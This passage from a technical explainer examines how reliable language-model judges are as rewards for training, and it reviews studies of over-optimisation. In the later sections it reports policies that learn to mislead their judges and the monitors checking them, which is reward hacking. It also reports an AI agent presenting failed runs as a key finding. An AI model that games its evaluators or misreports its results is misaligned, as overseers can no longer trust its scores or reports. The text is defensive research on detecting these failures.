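| Sum | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

In this invented case, A wins. The method reduced the share of sets with these problems by about three quarters, from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o and from 7.2% to 1.9% for Llama. Accuracy improved much less, so a judge can become more consistent and still be wrong about as often as before. The share of verdicts that matched the human-checked answer rose from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama. Some of that rise may reflect fewer ties, because a tie counted as wrong whenever the checked answer had a winner.

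The researchers also compared each judge's scores with its pairwise comparisons. The two conflicted on 28.0% of pairs for GPT-4o and 23.3% for Llama. These figures overstate how often the two methods pick opposite winners, because a tied score also counts as a conflict if the comparison prefers one answer, and ties are common on a scale from 1 to 5. When the researchers instead asked for a score out of 100 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, conflicts fell to 22.6% for GPT-4o and 14.9% for Llama.

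Each conflict is a pair of texts for which the reward depends on the format of the question. Finer scores reduce the number of such pairs, but they don't show which format gave the correct result for the rest.

### A judge that rates the day instead of the rule

A judge can agree closely with people overall and still be useless for choosing between candidate rules. Suppose it is easy to write a good rule for one day and hard for another. On the easy day, three rules deserve 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. On the hard day, three others deserve 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. A judge gives 0.90 to every rule on the easy day and 0.50 to every rule on the hard day. Across all six rules, the judge's scores correlate at 0.98 with the deserved ones, but a policy that relied on this judge could only pick at random among the three rules on either day.

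Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a less extreme version of this problem. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, three from a 70-billion-parameter model and one from a larger model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the highest score won, with ties broken at random. The measure of success was recovery:

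$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\bar O_{\text{judge}}-\bar O_{\text{random}}}{\bar O_{\text{best}}-\bar O_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $\bar O$ is the average reference score of the answers chosen by the judge, at random, or by a perfect selector. If random choice averaged 0.70 and perfect choice 0.80, a judge whose choices averaged 0.75 would have a recovery of 50%.

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

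The correlation among answers to the same prompt was only 0.27, and even that figure contributes very little to the overall correlation, which splits into two parts:

$$r=r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_J B_O}+r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{W_J W_O}$$

$B_J$ and $B_O$ are the shares of variation in the judge's and the reference scores that come from differences between prompts, and $W_J$ and $W_O$ are the shares from differences between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg reports within-prompt shares of 26% for the judge and 19% for the reference. The second part is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose among answers to the same prompt.

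Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 could use 101 scores but used only about 20, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Landesberg tested whether coarse scores were the cause by rounding them to 20 levels, which changed almost nothing. However, this test could hardly have shown a difference, because the judge was already using only about 20 levels.

Obviously bad answers in a test set can hide a judge's difficulty with close comparisons. Each prompt had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer, which the main analysis left out. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. A developer should report results on obviously bad rules and close comparisons separately.

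Landesberg also tried five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge's overall correlation was higher than its within-prompt correlation, but the size of the problem varied widely. GPT-5.2 captured more than two thirds of the possible gain, and much stronger models have appeared since, so 21% is not a good estimate of what a current judge would capture.

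All these figures depend on the reference scores, which came with the data and may not be human ratings. Landesberg and Narayan's earlier study, which also used five chatbot configurations, took its reference scores from GPT-5. If a model related to GPT-5.2 supplied the scores here, shared preferences could explain part of GPT-5.2's lead.

A small pilot used a setup closer to that of RBRL, in which one model writes all the candidates. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The recovery estimate is imprecise because there were so few prompts. Still, the result suggests that a developer should test a judge on candidates from the same source as those in training, because they may be harder to tell apart than answers from several systems.

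### A judge's preference for its own writing

Because RBRL's judge scores only rules that the same model wrote, a uniform preference for its own writing cancels out. The preference matters when someone else wrote one of the candidates. Suppose the model's best rule deserves 0.7 and an official adds a rule that deserves 0.8. If the judge scores its own writing 0.15 too high, the model's rule wins by 0.85 to 0.80, and the policy learns to ignore the official's rule.

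Recent evidence suggests this concern is realistic. *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* describes a large experiment in which language models screened résumés. The models consistently preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for content quality. Such a preference does little harm in training when the texts are equally good, but it would teach the policy something false if it outweighed a real difference in quality, as in the example of the official's rule.

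A judge may also prefer its own text because it can't detect its flaws. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If it had judged its own report, it might have accepted the finding for the same reason that it made the mistake.

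A developer can distinguish self-preference from poor judgment by replacing the judge's own text with an equally flawed one from another model. If the judge prefers the replacement just as often, the problem is poor judgment. Switching to a judge from another developer avoids self-preference, but the new judge may still overlook the same mistakes.

### Criteria with too much or too little spread

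Errors can also be limited to some of the criteria in a rubric. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to identify unreliable criteria without new human ratings. They had Llama 3 70B score pairs of chatbot answers on ten safety criteria, such as whether an answer avoids stereotypes. People had already chosen the better answer in each of about 70,000 pairs, so the researchers could calculate how often each criterion gave that answer the higher score.

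They compared this accuracy with the entropy of the scores, a measure of how evenly they spread over the scale:

$$H_k=-\sum_z p_k(z)\ln p_k(z)$$

where $p_k(z)$ is the share of answers that receive score $z$ on criterion $k$. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common. Criteria with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another, and −0.93 on both combined. Li and colleagues suggest that widely spread scores resemble random guessing.

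Their method gives such criteria less weight:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The parameter $\tau$ controls how strongly entropy affects the weights and defaults to 2. The table applies the formula to three invented criteria, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Scores on the criterion | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| All five scores equally common | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| 80% of answers get a 5, 20% get a 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
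| Every answer gets a 5 | 0 | 0.45 |

The criterion with no spread gets the most weight, although it can't tell any two answers apart. The paper counts a tie as a failure, so this criterion's accuracy would be zero. RBRL's compatibility question would get the highest possible weight for the same reason. This would do no direct harm in GRPO, which rescales the remaining differences, but in RBRL it would reduce the influence of the two useful questions relative to the environment reward. A developer should remove constant criteria before applying the formula.

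On a set of safety tests, a small reward model with these weights chose the better answer 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 84.2% for random ones. Most of the gain came from one of the five tests, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, the gain over equal weights was 5.4 points and came mainly from another test. The method seems to help, but a developer can't easily predict on which tests.

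The explanation for the effect is less convincing than the correlation. Li and colleagues offer a proof that training would give a criterion with maximum entropy almost no weight, but they assume that such a criterion doesn't score better answers higher. That assumption can be false, because high entropy can come from real differences between answers as well as from noise. If answers varied evenly from terrible to excellent, a perfect criterion would use all five scores equally often and still rank every pair correctly.

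For heat rules, a developer could tell noise from a consistent distinction by scoring each rule several times. If a rule gets 2, 5 and 3 on three attempts, the spread is mostly noise. If one candidate always gets a 2 and another on the same day always gets a 5, the criterion distinguishes them consistently, but the developer would still need officials to confirm that the distinction is right.

### What the remedies fix

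GPT-5 often gives different answers the same score, so an alternative is to ask it to compare answers directly. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs, and the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. But for choosing the best of four answers, scoring worked better than comparing every pair. The table gives the recovery for each method.

| Task | Judge | Separate scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
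| Better of two, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of four, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing all the pairs also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples for the best-of-four tests were small, and GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was 79.8%, compared with 21.0% on the main set of prompts. This gap suggests that the results depend heavily on the prompts and reference scores, so a developer should test both methods on the actual candidates.

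There is little good evidence here that asking the judge to reason before it scores makes it more accurate. Landesberg tested this on 300 prompts and found that accuracy fell from 39% to 35% when the judge reasoned first, while its replies grew from 6 tokens to 287. With so few prompts, the four-point fall could be chance, but a large improvement is unlikely. Wang and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had learned to reason from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning version's scores conflicted with its comparisons on 58.8% of pairs, compared with 29.7% for the original. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge. Both models are small and old, so this result is weak evidence about current reasoning models.

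Calling one judge repeatedly mainly reduces random error and ties. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the scores. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Repeating the scoring only for the two leading answers, and only when they were close, gave 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

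Averaging several judges can also reduce bias if their biases differ. Suppose three judges add 0.010, 0.004 and −0.002 per word. Their average bonus is 0.004, so rule A gets 0.8 + 0.06 = 0.86 and rule B gets 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78, and the better rule again scores higher. If all three added 0.010, averaging would not help. Averaging can reduce self-preference in the same way. If only one of the three judges wrote the candidate and adds 0.15 to its score, the average bonus is 0.05, which is too small to put the candidate above the official's rule in the earlier example. A jury's agreement with experts on medical reasoning suggests that averaging can work in practice, but that study didn't separate reduced bias from reduced noise.

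Rescaling judge scores to match reference ratings improves the overall correlation more than it improves the choices made from the scores. Across his five judges, Landesberg found that a conversion that preserves the order of the scores raised the correlation by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 points. A conversion that also took length into account raised the correlation by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points. However, among pairs with different scores, the share in which the better answer scored higher fell by 3.7 points. Part of that fall may occur because using length breaks ties, which adds more of the difficult pairs to the count.

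Another option is to send doubtful cases to a person or a stronger judge. The gap between the top two scores is a poor guide to which cases are doubtful, because it was almost always zero. Landesberg had more success asking the judge for a range with a 95% chance of containing the right score. When a quarter of the prompts could go to the reference judge, choosing those with the widest ranges captured 26% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 5% for choosing those with the smallest gaps. The ranges were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but their relative widths still helped identify doubtful cases.

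None of these remedies would remove a bias that every available judge shares. If they all rate long rules as more thorough, swapping the order doesn't help, because they favor the longer rule in either position. Averaging makes the wrong choice more certain, and the judges may report narrow ranges because each one scores consistently. The padded rules would still expose the error, because the developer knows in advance that the extra 30 words add nothing.

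## What happens when a system is trained against a judge

Testing a judge on padded rules shows how it scores rules that exist before training. Training changes which rules it has to score, so a judge that agreed with people at first may later disagree with them.

Training a system against a judge can lead to over-optimisation, in which the judge's scores rise but quality doesn't. Many researchers call this reward hacking, especially when the system has learned to exploit particular flaws in the judge.

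### Why stronger selection finds more of the judge's mistakes

A text can get a high score because it is good or because the judge has overrated it. The higher the score, the more of it is likely to be error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. If the errors average zero, it is

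$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid J]=\mu+(J-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $J$ is the judge's score, $q$ the score the text deserves, $\mu$ the average score, and $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variances of quality and error. Suppose heat rules average 0.6 and the two variances are equal. A rule that scores 0.7 then deserves 0.65 on average, and one that scores 0.9 deserves only 0.75.

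Errors of this kind make selection less effective, but choosing higher scores still leads to better rules. Quality falls only if the judge is badly wrong about some texts. Suppose that one rule in 1,000 deserves a score of 0.1 but the judge gives it a perfect 1.0, and that quality and error each have a standard deviation of 0.07. The table shows what happens when a developer always picks the highest-scoring of several candidates.

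| Candidates | Chance that one is misleading | Average judge score of the choice | Average deserved score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.97 | 0.34 |

The judge's score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who looked only at that column would choose the last row. A test of the judge on 100 ordinary rules would probably not have included a misleading rule.

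### Measurements since 2022

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used the small models' scores either to pick the best of many answers or to train a policy, and tracked how the large model scored the resulting answers.

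Under both methods, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the original policy and the new one, so it measures how far the system has moved. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the early gain and the later loss, and differ between the two methods. Larger reward models and more labels led to better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models were barely better than chance.

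Some later methods train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in these methods too, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers. Correcting for length didn't eliminate it and may have made it worse.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges

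These experiments mostly used reward models that return only a number. A judge that reasons before it scores might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta with a similar design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored chatbot answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to judge from about 164,000 of its scores.

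The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score without writing out any reasoning first. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, and then improved through reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used each judge to train three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the reference judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

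Nearly all the policies eventually got almost the highest possible score from the judge they were trained against. But when that judge was a non-reasoning model, the reference judge's scores rose for a while and then fell steeply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising.

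The table compares these outcomes with each judge's agreement with the reference judge before policy training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Training judge | Agreement beforehand | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 0.88 | Reward hacking |
| Non-reasoning with a rubric, 14B | 0.90 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B | 0.86 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B | 0.89 | High |
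| Reasoning, 4B, without imitating the reference judge | 0.85 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, without imitating the reference judge | 0.86 | Reward hacking |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge before training did not reliably predict the result of training against it. Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while training against one with agreement of 0.86 led to high scores from the reference judge. Giving the non-reasoning judge a rubric that the reference judge had written for each instruction made it more accurate on ordinary answers but did not prevent reward hacking during training.

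Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and found that it had learned to consistently mislead the judge about the quality of its answers. The policy's scores had climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then risen sharply, probably because it had discovered the strategy by then. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn it about such outputs, but the judge still failed to detect them.

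The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares answers with those of a fixed model, this policy scored 89.6% for creative writing with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, about level with OpenAI's much stronger o3.

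A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, so whatever misled them misled it too. Policies trained against reasoning judges that hadn't imitated the reference judge didn't score well with it, which supports this explanation. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, so the study doesn't show that judges from every developer would fail. It also didn't test the much stronger models available now.

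### Wrong credit grows as training goes on

A rubric lets researchers count a judge's mistakes criterion by criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini (also RBRL's judge) or gpt-oss-120b as judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judge's verdicts but took no part in training.

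Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit, and counted how many all three panel members said it had failed:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had disagreed with the panel's majority on only 17% of medical verdicts and 24% of scientific ones. With gpt-oss-120b, a better judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

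Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. The most common, at 33% of cases, was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one part. A judge might make this mistake on RBRL's broad applicability question by crediting a rule for its detail and overlooking the padding.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem, which a better judge can't solve. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a 1-to-7 scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including things, and only 9% rewarded being correct or leaving things out, so a longer answer with more mistakes could earn more reward.

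*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar split in medical consultations. Coverage of the required points rose by 5 percentage points, while appropriateness, measured on criteria the researchers had kept out of training, fell by 28. Two judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine, disagreed about science, and preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing.

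In the same study, a judge from the training judge's family sometimes passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. This happened on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half after. An agreement figure measured before training would therefore have been out of date by the end.

All these comparisons use stronger models as the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but that check has the same weakness as any check on ordinary answers. Direct human evidence is scarce. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, trained a health-coaching chatbot on a judge's preferences and had people rank some of the same replies. The judge and raters agreed on 77.5% of 80 pairs, and agreement fell as training progressed.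 The chatbot may have learned to exploit the judge, but its replies also became more alike and so harder to rank. With only 80 pairs, the size of the fall is also uncertain.

### Explanation writers tested on people

In the most relevant experiment, researchers would train a system to write explanations that a judge scores highly, then ask people whether the explanations had improved. No such experiment appears to have been published. RBRL comes close, but its policy only chooses rules, and its survey didn't compare versions with and without the judge reward. Yang and colleagues tested explanations on people, but left out the version trained directly on the model readers' probabilities. *The Answer Lies Within* (2025) reports that people scored explanations more highly after training, but its reward didn't come from a judge.

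The nearest substitute is an experiment in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), in which volunteers decided whether a person or an AI had written a short text, using a few hints about what to look for. The 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions. When the hints came from leading language models, the volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

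Shu and colleagues then trained a simulator, a set of small networks that predicts how people will decide after reading a text and its hints. The simulator supplied the reward for training Qwen 3.6 to write better hints:

$$r=\log \hat p(\text{correct human decision}\mid x,e)$$

where $x$ is the text and $e$ the hints. In a new experiment with people, the trained model's hints led to an estimated accuracy of 63.8%. The simulator was far from perfect. When two sets of hints for the same text had led to different human accuracy, it often picked the wrong one, and its ranking score was 64.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Its success supports the argument that a rough ranking can be enough for training.

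One comparison method replaced the human decisions with 21,000 decisions by Qwen 3.6 simulating a person, and kept everything else the same. Hints from the comparison methods led to accuracy 8 to 13 percentage points lower. In this task, a language model's guesses about people were a poor substitute for data about them, perhaps because the model can recognise AI-written text without the hints. Another comparison method, trained on human preferences, also did worse, so asking people which explanation they like would not have solved the problem.

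This is good evidence for basing the reward on what people do, but it doesn't directly test a judge reward. The simulated people made decisions instead of scoring the quality of the hints. The hints also helped people judge a text, whereas an official reading a heat rule wants to know what the system will do.

### Choosing a rule and training its writer

Liu and colleagues' policies could change every word they wrote, whereas RBRL's policy can only choose among five rules from a fixed language model. No study has tested how much this restriction protects RBRL from over-optimisation, so any estimate rests on reasoning alone.

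Suppose the language model writes a misleading rule once in every 1,000. A set of five candidates then includes one at most 0.5% of the time, so even a policy that always picked the misleading rule would pick one no more often than that. Training the model removes this limit, because each reward for a misleading rule makes the model more likely to write another. If every update raised the odds of a misleading rule by 5%, half of all rules would be misleading after about 140 updates.

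Gao and colleagues' measure of distance leads to the same conclusion. Picking the best of $n$ texts moves a system by

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 0.8 for five candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, the largest number they tried. RBRL also searches much less. It scores one rule per step, or 2,000 in a run of 2,000 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues' policies had written at least 700,000 answers by step 700.

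Choosing from a small set of candidates offers little protection against common faults. If 20% of candidates are clear but wasteful, such as "Warn whenever the heat index is above 90 °F", and candidates are independent, at least one will be available on 67% of days. A judge that overrates such rules can therefore push the policy towards them on most days, and only the environment reward counteracts this.

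Developers can also weaken the protection themselves by rewording the rule-writing prompt after every run and keeping the version with the highest judge scores. They are then training the writer by hand, and although a few dozen rounds are far weaker than reinforcement learning, each round can change all five candidates at once.

A writer trained on RBRL's three questions would probably come to write longer rules with more conditions. The applicability question rewards detail, so the writer might learn to add "on a weekday" or "if humidity is rising" whether or not those conditions matter to health. This would resemble what happened to the medical answers, but nobody has tried it with rules.

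### A second judge that takes no part in training

The most practical safeguard is to have another judge score the policy's texts at intervals. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes doing this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the other judge's scores fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. The paper points out that a fixed bias in either judge can't cause this pattern.

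A bias that depends on the text can still lower the second judge's scores when the policy hasn't gotten worse. If that judge marks down long rules for their length and the policy learns to write longer ones, the policy's scores will fall even if the extra words are useful. Someone has to read a sample of the rules before concluding that the policy has gotten worse.

The second judge should come from a different developer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge detected the decline but understated it. The second judge should also score some texts without the rubric, because a judge that applies the same incomplete rubric will approve the same faults. Even then, Liu and colleagues' results show that two judges can be misled together, so rising scores from the second judge don't prove that the texts have improved, though falling scores are a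 useful warning.

### Fresh human ratings

People read about 100 outputs and discovered what gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 had missed. A developer of heat rules could ask officials to check 100 rules at the start of a training run and after every 500 steps. A run of 2,000 steps would need five checks of two and a half hours each, which together take a quarter of the time needed to score every rule by hand.

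The officials should mainly read rules that the judge has passed, since those earn reward. If they reject 10% of these rules at the start and 30% later, samples of 100 will show the change clearly, but a rise from 10% to 15% could easily be chance. The officials need new rules each time, because the judge's errors can change as the policy does.

Fluent text can mislead people too, so in some of the checks, officials should predict the system's decisions from the rules instead of rating the rules.

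### Limits on drift, and stopping early

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{judge}}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the starting one and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. This limits how far the policy moves but doesn't affect whether it moves towards better texts or misleading ones. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early, with no better result for a given distance. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and reward hacking occurred with all of them. Shu and colleagues used penalties for drift and for length in their successful experiment, but it is unclear how much either contributed.

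Stopping early works only if the developer knows when to stop, and the training judge's score does not show when. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, that score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, long after the panel's scores had peaked. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, also peaked at step 200. By step 450, the policy had lost a quarter of its gain.

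One proposed signal doesn't need another judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. When the gap stopped shrinking, the panel's scores had usually stopped rising too, and the gap's lowest point and the scores' peak were never more than 100 steps apart. The signal can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out. RBRL couldn't use it, because the model that writes its rules never changes.

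In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reference judge's score was still rising late in training with the reasoning judges. Stopping at the highest score would therefore have selected a policy that had become very good at misleading judges. The sudden jump after 700 steps would have been a better signal, if it had prompted someone to stop the run and read the outputs.
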